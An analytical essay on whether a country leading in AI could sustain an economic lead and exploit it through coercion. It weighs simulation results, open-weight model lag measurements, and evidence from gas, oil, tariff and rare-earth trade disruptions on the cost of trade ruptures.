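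Clayton and colleagues find that this kind of power rises disproportionately as a country comes close to controlling the whole supply of an input. Suppose another country buys AI services from several suppliers, with an elasticity of substitution of 2 between them. If it loses a supplier that provided half of its AI spending, and the others don't change their prices, the same overall service costs it twice as much. The service becomes ten times as expensive if the lost supplier had a 90% share, and twenty times if it had 95%.

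An AI leader could gain this position over much of the world if other countries ran their factories, hospitals and armies on its systems. But it might still need foreign machines and minerals, and a country that was the only source of one of them would have the same kind of power over the leader. If the leader threatened to cut off AI services, the only supplier of its chip-making machines could threaten to stop selling them. The leader would do better to threaten countries that needed its AI but sold it nothing essential.

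The leader could also pressure companies instead of governments. In separate work on choosing targets, Clayton and colleagues show that a powerful country gains most from demands that cost a company little compared with what they are worth to the country. For example, a machine maker might lose a tenth of its sales by refusing to supply the leader's rival. That loss could be small compared with the value of keeping access to the leader's AI, and the refusal might give the leader years of advantage.

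Partners that expect such treatment can look for other suppliers before they are threatened. In the example of AI services, a country that cut the leader's share of its spending from 90% to 80% would halve the cost of being cut off, from ten times the original price to five times. Clayton and colleagues estimate that countries could gain much of the security they want by diversifying a few key sectors, with little overall loss of trade. But they expect world trade and finance to become inefficiently fragmented if each country acts alone. A leader that used its power too freely could therefore lose trade gradually, even if no single threat caused a rupture.

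## How large and how lasting the gain from an AI lead would be

A leader whose rivals will catch up within months has little time to profit from coercion or a broken agreement, while one whose lead keeps widening might profit for decades. Most technological leads have faded as other countries copied the technology, and people disagree about whether AI would be different.

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026), an economist at the American research organisation RAND, tries to work out when an AI lead would last. He uses the title phrase for a regime in which economic feedback widens an early lead instead of eroding it, so that the follower cannot restore the balance in time for it to matter.

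### How a lead could widen or close

Sytsma's model tracks four gaps between a leading economy and a follower. The technology gap, x, is how much better the leader's AI is. The deployment gap, z, is how much more widely the leader's economy uses AI. The hardware gap, h, is how much more capacity the leader has to run AI, such as chips and data centres, and the capital gap, k, covers other assets, such as factories. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so 0 means the two are equal, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means about a hundred times as much.

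If hardware is plentiful, the first two gaps change each year by

change in x = λ × x + β × z

change in z = ρ × x − f × z

λ (lambda) is the effect of the technology gap on itself. It is negative if the follower catches up by copying, and positive if better AI helps the leader build still better AI faster than the follower can copy it. β (beta) measures how much the leader learns from using AI, ρ (rho) how much better AI leads to wider use, and f how quickly the follower catches up in using it.

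With no other effects, the technology gap halves in five years if λ is −0.14 and doubles in 17 months if λ is 0.5. Because the gap is a logarithm, doubling it squares the leader's advantage. AI that was 1.5 times as good as the follower's would be 2.25 times as good after 17 months and about five times as good after 34.

A lead can also widen when λ is negative. If λ is −0.2 and f is 0.2, each gap would shrink on its own. But if β and ρ are also both 0.3, wider use improves the technology and better technology widens its use fast enough that both gaps eventually grow by about 10% a year. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel.

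A hardware shortage can stop the flywheel, because the leader learns only from the AI it has the chips to run. The hardware gap changes by

change in h = μ × y − g × h

where y is the income gap, μ (mu) measures how strongly higher income feeds investment in hardware, and g is how quickly the follower catches up in building it. Suppose g is 0.2 and μ is 0.05, which corresponds roughly to putting an extra 5% of GDP into AI infrastructure each year. The gaps in the example would then close unless β were above 0.6. With learning that strong, the leader's income pays for hardware, the hardware lets it use more AI, and what it learns raises its income again. The follower can't afford to keep up, so the shortage protects the lead.

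If investment responds quickly and hardware is plentiful, the income gap, y, equals x + z. If investment responds slowly, the income gap also depends on the capital gap, which moves only 7% to 12% of the way towards the income gap each year. This slow response mostly delays the widening of the lead.

Nobody knows the real values of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges (a Monte Carlo simulation). λ ranged from −0.30 to 0.50, for example, and β and ρ from 0 to 1. Each run began with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, during which the leader pulled ahead in technology, deployment and hardware for reasons outside the model. The largest two-year head start would by itself put the leader at about seven times the follower's level in each of the three. The head start then faded, and the run continued to year 20.

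### What happened in the simulations

The table gives the share of runs in which the lead eventually closes and the share in which the leader's income reaches a hundred times the follower's within 20 years.

| Head start | Lead closes (fast investment) | Hundredfold gap (fast investment) | Lead closes (slow investment) | Hundredfold gap (slow investment) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 20% | 46% | 24% | 39% |
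| 6 months | 20% | 53% | 22% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 57% | 20% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 62% | 20% | 58% |

To become a hundred times richer than the follower in 20 years, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. In the runs missing from the table, the lead widens but does not reach a hundredfold, and after 20 years the leader's income is still only about 30% higher than the follower's on average.

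The lead closes in about a fifth of runs however long the head start is, because the feedbacks alone determine whether a gap closes. The head start only affects how large the gap is when the feedbacks start to dominate. The small differences between rows are due to chance.

Of the 2,024 runs that reach a hundredfold gap, 96% have a positive λ, meaning that the leader's AI progress reinforces itself. These runs take about ten years on average to reach the gap, and *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a shorter essay on the same model, notes that a few take only three. In 80 of the remaining runs, the leader reaches the gap by reinvesting its income in hardware, and in two it does so through the development flywheel. These slower routes typically take 14 or 15 years.

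Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. Under the harsher of two policies, which he calls full-stack denial, the follower restricts advanced chips and supply chains to slow the leader's research and data-centre construction. The strongest version prevents a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without self-reinforcing AI progress, but in only 12% of the cases with it. In the remaining self-reinforcing cases, it delays the gap by an average of 1.3 years. If the follower acts much earlier, it can prevent the gap in about a quarter of the self-reinforcing cases. The milder policy, keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, prevents the gap in fewer than 1% of the self-reinforcing cases and 19% of the others.

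A leader's partners might respond to coercion or a broken agreement with roughly this kind of denial. The 12% figure is only weak evidence that a leader with self-improving AI could ignore that threat, because the denial in the model is fairly gentle. Even the strongest version weakens the leader's learning and its investment in hardware by only about 30%, and it lowers λ by 0.06. A λ of 0.3 would fall to 0.24, and the lead would still widen rapidly. By contrast, a country that was the only source of an essential machine could stop selling it altogether.

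### Why these shares are not probabilities

About half of all the runs reach a hundredfold gap, but that share can't be read as the probability of one, because Sytsma chose the ranges and treated every value within them as equally likely. The result depends most on λ, which he varied from −0.30 to 0.50. Five-eighths of that range is above zero, and with the other ranges he chose, every positive value makes the lead widen. The lead therefore widens in at least five-eighths of the runs because of how he set the range for λ.

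Of 4,000 runs, about 2,500 should have had a positive λ, and 1,942 of those (78%) reached a hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the remaining 1,500 or so did (about 5.5%). A reader who thinks rivals will copy AI faster than the leader can use it to improve itself can rely mainly on the second figure.

The lower end of the range comes from research on how quickly technical knowledge loses its value. The upper end comes from a short calculation. AI software has recently improved as if the available computing power doubled every six months, which is 1.4 a year in logarithms. Sytsma supposes that automating AI research would make this four times as fast, an increase of three times the original pace. He then assumes that half of the progress matters to the wider economy and that rivals fail to pick up a quarter of the leader's extra progress:

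0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 ≈ 0.5

He chose the half and the quarter for simplicity. If rivals missed only 5% of the extra progress, the upper end would be about 0.1, and a quarter of the draws would be positive instead of five-eighths. The model can't show how long a lead would last, because the result depends so heavily on an assumption about how much rivals can copy.

He also assumes that the feedbacks stay the same for 20 years, although he says copying might speed up when the gap is large because the follower has more to gain. In that case, the lead could become very large and then stop growing instead of continuing to widen.

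An appendix on the model's limits explains that it includes little trade. Capital flows are the only link between the two economies. Both make the same single good, so the leader cannot run out of a particular foreign machine, and its hardware grows with its income whatever its suppliers decide. Sytsma notes that trade could widen or narrow the gap, since a follower that bought AI products from the leader would benefit from them but might have less reason to develop its own. He also leaves out third countries and alliances. In effect, the model sets T, the trade a leader would lose by coercion, to zero, so it cannot be used to judge whether that loss would restrain the leader.

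A hundredfold income gap also does not mean that the leader can coerce anyone. Sytsma says that a decisive economic advantage does not imply the ability to compel others by force, and that its military and political consequences depend on deterrence, institutions and choices outside the model. The leader in the model gets rich without threatening anyone, so its wealth is part of V, the value of a peaceful lead, which could be enormous if the model is right.

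The figures for different head starts are more useful for judging defection. Suppose a state would have a three-month head start if it kept an agreement to limit AI, and could extend it to two years by secretly breaking the agreement. If we treat the shares as probabilities for the sake of argument, its chance of a hundredfold gap would rise from 46% to 62% with fast investment and from 39% to 58% with slow investment. That is a substantial gain, but much smaller than the value of the whole lead.

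### Whether rivals would get the technology too

Davidson himself thinks diffusion, the spread of technology from the leader to others, is the best reason to doubt that one country could outgrow the rest of the world. If American AI runs foreign factories, as he expects, the buyers could learn a lot from it. Forethought points out that other countries can train their own models on the output of an AI sold online, and that nobody can realistically stop them from getting a few chips or robots and taking them apart.

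A company can reveal its methods without selling anything. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it published a graph of how the results improved with more computing time. Davidson thinks this alone made similar systems much easier to build. Copying also explains why countries that are behind can grow faster than the leader, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century.

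A ban on selling AI abroad would make the leading country poorer but raise its share of future world output. Davidson doubts that Americans would want to shut out other democracies and make everyone poorer, including themselves, although a small group that had seized power might do it. A bloc of allies might also withhold AI from authoritarian countries to outgrow them, and export controls on AI chips are a step in that direction.

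This also affects how much the risk of losing trade restrains a leader. A leader that sells its AI everywhere has many customers to lose, but its lead probably won't last long. Keeping its AI at home may extend the lead and put fewer sales at risk. So the leaders with the most to gain from exploiting a lasting lead may be the ones that export least, though they could still depend on foreign suppliers.

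The value of a lead depends on how quickly others copy it. Suppose a lead raises a country's income by 20% at first, and the advantage then fades at a steady rate while the rest of the country's income stays constant. If the advantage halves every five years, it is worth about 17 months' income in total. If it halves every year, it is worth three and a half months' income, and if it halves every three months, less than four weeks' income. Only the part of this gain that the leader could not have earned peacefully counts towards W − V. A short lead is worth exploiting mainly if the leader can quickly turn it into something permanent, such as control of territory or resources.

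Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that inventing a technology first matters most. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries rose in past industrial revolutions by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as machine tools, throughout their economies. Before the First World War, Germany led in chemistry, but the United States became the leading economy, partly because it had more ordinary engineers who could put new machinery to use.

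The United States does not clearly lead in adoption today. *AI's Economic Winners*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, cites a Microsoft estimate that the country ranked 24th in the share of people using generative AI in the second half of 2025, with the United Arab Emirates and Singapore near the top. The White House reports that Americans account for only 19% of visits to ChatGPT. But these figures measure only how widely AI is used, and a country where a few large companies have rebuilt their work around AI might gain more than one where most people use it to write emails.

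China's strategy fits Ding's argument better. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from the congressional commission that once recommended a Manhattan Project for AI, says American labs are betting on the most powerful models, while China develops AI openly and deploys it quickly across its economy. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says China's AI Plus programme aims to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, education and government services.

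Ding's view is fairly easy to reconcile with Sytsma's model. Wider use raises income in the model just as better technology does, and also helps improve the technology. The essay *Decisive Economic Advantage* suggests that a country might gain a decisive advantage by winning in deployment and infrastructure without having the best models. In that case, the country with the best AI would not be the one with the most to gain from exploiting a lead.

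### How far behind the followers are now

The lag between the best proprietary models and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, gives some idea of how fast AI spreads. The leading proprietary models are American and the best open-weight models are Chinese. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag as the time since a publicly available proprietary model first reached an open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days for the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 177 days for the best American one, Amazon's Ergo.

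Other measurements give somewhat longer gaps:

- Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average gap of four months between January and May 2026. That was about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.
- In cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of six to seven months in October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute had found four to seven months, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).
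- *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison using 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones.

Developers can tune a model to do well on a public test more easily than on a private one they haven't seen, so the real gap is probably larger than the public scores imply. Raschka adds that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. A government that wanted to exploit its country's lead might have access to those models.

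Observers disagree about which way the gap is moving. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's output). In CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, Chris McGuire argues that the American lead is holding and that export controls are working. *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) suggests that the American bet on frontier models may be losing ground to cheaper open ones. Epoch AI put the average gap at about three months in October 2025, so it had not changed much by the following spring.

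A gap of a few months can be worth very little or a great deal, depending on how fast the economy grows. Suppose two economies follow the same path, with one three months behind the other. At 2% growth the leader's output is half a percent larger. If output doubles every year, it is 19% larger, and if output doubles every month, it is eight times as large. A nine-month gap would make the leader 68% larger with yearly doubling and 512 times as large with monthly doubling. So the economic gap can grow large even if the gap between models stays steady, and the same is true in Davidson's growth equation.

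A lead in AI depends on computing power and electricity as well as models. According to the White House, the United States had about 74% of the world's computing capacity for AI in May 2025, and Chinese developers trained nearly all their models on American hardware. Brookings says a shortage of computing power holds back Chinese labs, particularly startups. A country can quickly download a rival's model but still lack the data centres to run millions of copies of it. China has an advantage in electricity, generating twice as much as the United States, according to CFR.

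### Growth forecasts, cautious and explosive

The White House asks whether AI could cause a "second Great Divergence", like the one that separated industrialising countries from the rest in the nineteenth century, but most of the estimates it has collected imply a much smaller effect. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise American GDP by 0.9% to 1.6% over ten years. Goldman Sachs expects a 7% rise in world GDP over the same period, and a paper from the Bank for International Settlements gives the highest range for the United States, 20% to 45%.

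The top of that range works out to only 3.8% a year of extra growth. If the United States got all of it and its rivals got none, the American economy would gain 45% on them in ten years. A hundredfold gap in 20 years would require a gain of 900% in the first ten. Apart from calculations in which AI can do all human work, none of the White House's estimates comes close to Sytsma's extreme outcomes.

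Most of these forecasts are little help in estimating what a national lead is worth. Goldman Sachs's 7% is for the whole world, and if every country gained 7%, none would pull ahead. The same is true of explosive growth that every country shares. Estimating the gain from a lead also requires assumptions about who gets the growth first and how long the others take to follow.

The White House argues that recent investment seems to rule out the lowest estimates. In the first half of 2025, AI-related investment alone added to GDP at an annual rate of 1.3%. But spending on things like data centres counts towards GDP while they are being built, whether or not they turn out to be useful. It is therefore weak evidence against Acemoglu's low estimate, which rests on AI raising productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, according to CFR.

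### What the evidence so far shows

In March 2026 Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said the effects of generative AI had hardly begun to show in the American economy. Productivity had started rising four or five years earlier, but he did not think generative AI was the reason.

His remarks are evidence against an explosion that had already begun by then, but much weaker evidence against one still to come, because new technologies usually take years to show up in productivity. In a European Central Bank survey in late 2025, which CFR cites, only 7% of more than 5,000 firms used AI significantly, and 27% did not use it at all. Showing that the United States is pulling ahead would also require comparing its productivity with that of China and other rivals, and separating the effect of AI from everything else that makes countries grow at different rates.

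The evidence on AI research bears more directly on λ. For λ to be positive, AI must speed up AI research, and the leader must prevent its rivals from sharing too much of the benefit. The White House offers a little evidence on the first condition by citing METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that the length of the software tasks AI can complete had doubled every seven months for six years. That progress is fast, but its steady rate gives no sign that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The computing power developers used to train their models had also grown about fourfold each year, which could explain much of the improvement. The finding is also about AI in general, so it does not show whether one country was pulling away.

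Raschka's measurements are more informative about the second condition. When the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, it was 130 days behind the best public proprietary models. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. The gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by 3 December.

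These delays did not lengthen, as they probably would have if American AI had been improving itself faster than Chinese labs could copy it. But three releases are a small sample, and a delay of the same length covers more progress if AI is improving faster.

So far, followers have kept up fairly well with what the leading labs release. If the fastest progress is in unreleased models, the gap could already be larger than outsiders can measure.

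## What a rupture would cost and whether AI growth makes it cheaper

The shorter an AI lead lasts, the less trade a government can lose by exploiting it and still come out ahead. Most estimates of what the United States would lose are small, because its economy is large and makes most of what it uses. But these estimates usually assume the country has years to adjust, and many average over all imports, from shoes to chips.

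### What the estimates count

Arnaud Costinot and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare (2018) estimate in *The US Gains from Trade* that ending all foreign trade would make the United States poorer by 2% to 8% of GDP each year, even after its economy had adjusted.

The simplest calculation of this kind needs only two numbers. Let λ be the share of a country's spending that goes on its own goods. Let ε be the trade elasticity, roughly the percentage by which imports fall, relative to purchases at home, when they become 1% dearer. The loss from ending all trade is then

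1 − λ^(1/ε)

If 91% of American spending goes on American goods, the loss is 1.9% of income when ε is 5 and 4.6% when ε is 2. *The Long and Short (Run) of Trade Elasticities* (Boehm, Levchenko and Pandalai-Nayar, 2023) found that ε is about 2 in the long run but only about 0.76 in the first year after a tariff changes. At 0.76 the loss would be 12%. The formula describes a country that has already adjusted, so 12% is only a rough guide to the first year, but it suggests that a sudden break costs much more than the long-run figures.

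Averaging across industries also hides the imports that matter most. Ralph Ossa showed in *Why Trade Matters After All* (2015) that the estimated gains from trade are considerably larger when economists treat industries separately, because a few goods with poor substitutes account for much of the total.

The table adds estimates for less complete breaks in trade. The World Trade Organization published its figure in April 2025, when American tariffs on China had passed 100%. The range for partial fragmentation comes from research cited in the International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* for April 2026 (IMF 2026). The 2023 estimate from the Kiel Institute, a German research centre, is for Germany, and the 2024 estimate from Bloomberg Economics is for a war over Taiwan.

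| Trade that ends | Who bears the loss | Period | Loss of output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All foreign trade | United States | Long run | 2% to 8% |
| Trade between two rival blocs | World | Long run | Nearly 7% |
| Some trade between countries, from mild to severe cases | World | After 10 years | 0.3% to 7% |
| Western trade with China, ended suddenly | Germany | First year | About 5% |
| Western trade with China, ended suddenly | Germany | Long run | About 1.5% |
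| Trade and chip supplies in a war over Taiwan | World | First year | About 10% |
| Trade and chip supplies in a war over Taiwan | United States | First year | About 7% |

Germany's loss is more than three times as large in the first year as in the long run. The American loss from a war over Taiwan is close to the highest estimate of the loss from ending all American trade, even though most of that trade would continue. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and nobody could replace its factories within a year. The Taiwan figures also include a shock to financial markets.

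None of these estimates accounts for explosive growth. Davidson argues that a fast-growing economy soon makes up its losses. That holds only if the economy can keep growing without the imports it loses, which depends on what those imports are.

### How much trade stops in a conflict

The estimates also assume that a certain amount of trade ends, but that amount has varied greatly between actual conflicts. According to *Trade in the shadow of war* (Thoenig, 2024), Reuven Glick and Alan Taylor studied wars between 1870 and 1997 and found that trade between countries at war fell by 85%, while those countries' trade with everyone else fell by 12%. Both kinds of trade took about ten years to return to normal after the fighting.

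A small percentage fall in trade with other countries can cost a leader more than a large percentage fall in trade with its opponent. If a leader does a tenth of its trade with its opponent, an 85% fall in that trade costs it 8.5% of its total trade. A 12% fall in its trade with everyone else costs it another 10.8%.

Glick and Taylor estimate that the Second World War cost the countries that fought it an average of 6.6% of GDP in every later year, and that their lost trade cost them 2.5%. Trade is a much larger share of the damage in these estimates than in those by Mayer and colleagues, where it is less than a tenth.

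Milder conflicts stop much less trade. Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig found that in disputes after 1950, including some well short of full-scale war, trade between the opponents fell by about 38% and their trade with other countries didn't change. At that rate, the leader in the example would lose less than 4% of its trade. This estimate is probably the better guide to how much trade a limited act of coercion would stop, although no country in that period depended on foreign chips as AI developers do now.

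Some trade continues even between enemies. Thoenig cites research showing that Russia's share of Ukraine's exports fell from 25.7% in 2012 to 9.9% in 2016, after their conflict began in 2014, but Russia was still Ukraine's largest trading partner. Even a diplomatic dispute can reduce trade without sanctions. France's opposition to the 2003 invasion of Iraq reduced its trade with the United States by about 9%.

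Worsening relations between the great powers have reduced trade fairly little so far. The Econbrowser post *Aizenman, Desbordes and Saadaoui*, about a working paper by those three economists, reports that worsening relations since 2015 have put more than $330 billion of trade at risk, half of it between the United States and China. That is roughly 2.4% of world trade in 2015, and it overstates the harm because it doesn't account for goods that countries sold to other buyers instead.

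### Germany without Russian gas

In 2022, economists had a rare chance to check their forecasts of a sudden rupture. Russia invaded Ukraine, and Germany, which got more than half of its imported gas from Russia, had to decide whether to stop buying it. Prognos, a consultancy working for a Bavarian business association, calculated that an abrupt halt would reduce German output by 12.7% over the second half of the year. In *What if?* (2022), Rüdiger Bachmann, David Baqaee and colleagues expected that ending all energy imports from Russia would reduce output by 0.5% to 3%.

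They disagreed largely about how easily the economy could substitute for gas. Suppose gas makes up 1% of the value of a country's output, and the supply falls by 30%. If every product needs a fixed amount of gas, output also falls by 30%. Under the formula used earlier for AI and imports, output falls by 2.3% if the elasticity of substitution is 0.1 and by 0.4% if it is 0.5. So even a slight ability to make do with less gas prevents most of the loss.

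Germany kept buying Russian gas, but Russia stopped deliveries through its main pipeline at the end of August 2022. Benjamin Moll, Moritz Schularick and Georg Zachmann (2023) found in *The Power of Substitution* that Germany bought more gas from other countries and used about a fifth less. Production fell sharply in the industries that used the most energy, but not in industry as a whole. Some chemical companies, for instance, imported ammonia instead of making it from gas. The German economy grew in 2022 and shrank by less than 1% in 2023.

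The optimists were right about gas, but Germany had several advantages that an AI leader might not have. It had about six months' warning, a mild winter and a government willing to spend heavily on relief. Most importantly, it could still buy gas from other sellers, such as Norway, whereas only ASML sells the most advanced chip-making machines. Importing ammonia also required trading partners willing to sell it, so substituting imports would be harder in a rupture with many countries at once.

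More recently, in 2026, war in the Middle East closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil. According to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026), the IMF estimated in October that the closure alone would have taken 0.9 percentage points off world growth that year. Gulf producers sent some oil by other routes, other countries pumped more and buyers drew on their stocks. These responses, together with the world economy's lower dependence on oil, reduced the loss to about 0.3 points.

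The harm could still grow as stocks run out. The IMF warned that oil inventories were falling towards levels at which prices could jump. A rupture may therefore do little harm at first, more as stocks run down, and less again once companies find replacements. A government that looked only at the first few months could badly misjudge the cost.

### Tariffs during the AI boom

President Trump raised tariffs in April 2025, while American companies were spending enormous sums on data centres. What followed is the nearest thing we have to a test of how a trade rupture would affect an economy that is growing because of AI. We can learn little about such an economy from the gas and oil cases.

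The tariffs Trump first announced brought the average rate to about 25%. The IMF then forecast that the American economy would grow by 1.8% in 2025, down from the 2.2% it had forecast the previous October. Actual growth was 2.1%. The world economy also beat the IMF's forecast, growing by 3.4% rather than 2.8%.

The IMF estimates that AI-related investment added about 0.5 percentage points to American growth in 2025, slightly more than the 0.4 points it had taken off its forecast. Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then its chief economist, said in October 2025 that this investment had helped to offset the drag from trade (Rugaber, 2025, *‘It was the internet then, it is AI now’*). *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (Adrian and Gourinchas, 2026) puts the same judgement more strongly in its title, but warns that the damage from trade disruptions is likely to build up over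 time.

AI was only one of the reasons world growth improved. The IMF attributes about a quarter of the improvement to tariffs doing less harm than it had expected, and the rest to several causes, including AI, government spending and easy credit. An extra half a percentage point of US growth directly adds only about 0.1 points to world growth.

AI growth can offset the loss of trade, but it doesn't make that loss smaller. If tariffs took away 0.4 points of growth and AI added 0.5, the country still ended up 0.4 points below where AI alone would have taken it. Likewise, an economy that has regained its old output is still below where it would have been without the loss.

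The boost came from companies building data centres, not from AI finding substitutes for foreign goods. A construction boom can hide a trade loss without helping the country replace what it used to import.

### The boom ran on imports

A large part of what went into those data centres came from abroad. Waugh (2026), in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, used a language model to sort more than 18,000 product codes by whether the goods are used to build or run AI infrastructure. These goods include chips and servers, as well as products such as cooling equipment, power equipment and refined copper. They made up 23% of American imports in 2025. Their value had risen by 73% since 2023, while other imports had grown by 3%, which implies that their share of imports was about 15% in 2023.

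Mexico and Taiwan supply about half of US AI-related imports. China supplies less than 10%, according to *Much more than microchips* (Horwich, 2026). A rupture with China alone would therefore cut off far less AI equipment than a rupture with America's friends, unless China could also stop those friends from getting materials they need.

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that Federal Reserve economists estimated that AI spending contributed about 0.73 percentage points of this, after subtracting 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts. Without that subtraction, the contribution would have been nearly 1.2 points.

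This does not mean the economy would grow faster without the imports. When a company buys a foreign server, the purchase adds to investment and the import subtracts the same amount, because GDP counts only what the country produces. If the servers stopped arriving, the 0.45 points would disappear from both investment and imports. The country would also lose much of the 0.73, since there is little reason to build a data centre without servers.

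So the growth that offset the tariffs depended on continued trade. In a full rupture with its equipment suppliers, the United States would lose that offset along with everything else.

### What the tariffs left alone

The American government chose not to tax most of this equipment. Exemptions covered about 69% of AI-related imports in 2025, Horwich reports, and these goods faced an effective tariff of 4.5%, against 12.1% for other goods. Axios' *The AI boom's hidden cost* (2026) dates the widening of this gap to April 2025, when the government exempted consumer electronics and other AI inputs.

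The pattern continued in January 2026, when the US government put a 25% tariff on some advanced chips but exempted those going to American data centres (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). Hsiao (2026) reports in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that the US imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of the year, largely exempt from the tariff. The exemption was under review in August.

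On 25 November 2026, the US government published a draft list of new tariffs on Taiwanese goods, probably at 15% but possibly as high as 25%. The exemptions include goods that the United States has difficulty getting elsewhere and goods whose taxation could harm the whole economy. Servers, processors and memory chips would be exempt, according to the Taiwanese news report *301草案細節曝光 AI伺服器擬豁免* (羅敏庭, 2026). Computer power supplies, batteries and fans shipped separately would not be, unless they are for civil aircraft.

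Lobbying may explain some of these choices, and the government might want to attract fan factories as well as protect data centres. Still, the list gives a fair idea of which imports American officials think they can do without, and they seem to think fans are much easier to replace than processors.

Stan cites an estimate from the Computer and Communications Industry Association that applying the 25% tariff to data centres would cost the American economy $90 billion a year and lead companies to cancel, delay or move abroad about $450 billion of planned capacity. The association represents technology companies, which would pay the tariff, so the estimate may be high. But $90 billion is only about 0.3% of American GDP, and it reflects higher prices for equipment that companies can still buy.

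### Why a tariff is a weak test of a rupture

A tariff makes people give up the imports they value least. Buyers who badly need a foreign part keep buying it at the higher price, and the government collects the revenue. A rupture cuts off even the parts that buyers would have paid almost anything to get.

A small tariff costs the country as a whole roughly half the tariff rate times the value of the imports it prevents. If imports are worth 10% of GDP and a 10% tariff reduces them by a tenth, the country loses about 0.05% of GDP. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare's estimates of the loss from ending all trade are 40 to 160 times as large.

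A 10% tariff is close to what the United States actually charged. The average announced rate fell from 25% to about 18% by the end of 2025 as the government made deals and granted exemptions. The IMF found that importers were paying only about half of that. In July 2026, most imports from the countries targeted by the newest tariffs were exempt (Soni, 2026, *These countries are getting the biggest breaks from Trump’s new tariffs*).

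Other countries also did little to punish the United States. Rugaber reports that Gourinchas listed this among the reasons for the small effect, along with companies stocking up early and changing their supply routes. A country leading in AI could hardly count on the same restraint if it had used force or broken an important agreement.

Companies can avoid a disrupted trade route only if they can buy from somewhere else. American imports from China fell sharply in 2025, while imports from Taiwan, Vietnam and Mexico rose. However, Monroe (2026), in *AI-related inputs drove U.S. businesses' import growth in 2025*, finds that tariffs have so far failed to change how American businesses source their inputs. These findings could both be true if companies mostly moved orders from one foreign country to another without buying more at home. Switching suppliers this way would help in a rupture with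 China, but not in one with a broad group of suppliers.

The tariff episode therefore suggests that an economy with an AI boom can grow despite a moderate tax on its more replaceable imports. It provides almost no evidence about what would happen if the less replaceable imports stopped.

### Rare earths

In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. Rare earths are metals used in powerful magnets for car motors, drones, missiles and many other machines. China refines most of the world's supply and makes about 90% of the magnets.

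The US Geological Survey valued American imports of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2024 at about $170 million, or roughly 0.0006% of GDP. Magnets and finished products containing them were worth more, but the materials were still a negligible share of what the country bought. Yet within weeks carmakers were running short of magnets, and Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week in May 2025 because it could not get enough.

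The value of a trade is a poor guide to the cost of losing it, because losing even an input this small can do serious harm if nothing can replace it. Suppose the input makes up 0.001% of the value of output and a country loses half its supply. In the same formula as before, output falls by only 0.06% at an elasticity of 0.1, but by about 9% at 0.05. No whole economy depends on magnets as heavily as the second figure implies, since most businesses don't use them.

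The American government responded by bargaining. In June it agreed to lift some restrictions of its own, including one on chip-design software, in return for Chinese export licences. In October China announced much wider controls that would have covered some foreign-made products containing only traces of Chinese rare earths. President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all Chinese imports, and the stock market fell sharply, as Rugaber reports. Three weeks later, China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States halved the 20% tariff it had imposed over Chinese exports of chemicals used to make fentanyl.

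The episode doesn't prove that a country will always give way when it loses an essential input. China also made concessions, and it had its own reasons for wanting lower tariffs and American technology. Because the two governments settled, nobody found out how much a complete cutoff would have cost. But the threat of losing a few hundred million dollars' worth of Chinese goods helped bring the United States back to negotiations twice, even though it had been prepared to tax hundreds of billions of dollars' worth.

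Replacing the supply will also take years. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. The company planned to open a large new magnet factory in 2028. An American replacement for the most advanced chip-making machines would probably take much longer, because magnets are an old technology and the ore is already available in California.

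### Which imports AI has made easier to replace

Gas, oil and most of the goods that American tariffs covered were easy to replace. They had many sellers, buyers could use less, and the loss was a fraction of what people had feared. Substitutes are hard to find for rare-earth magnets, and probably for advanced chips and the machines that make them. One country or even one company controls most of the supply of each.

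AI growth has done little to move goods from the hard group to the easy one and, if anything, has made the United States buy more of the hard ones. A rising share of income spent on essential imports is one sign of a growing weak link, and American spending on AI-related imports has risen several times as fast as GDP since 2023.

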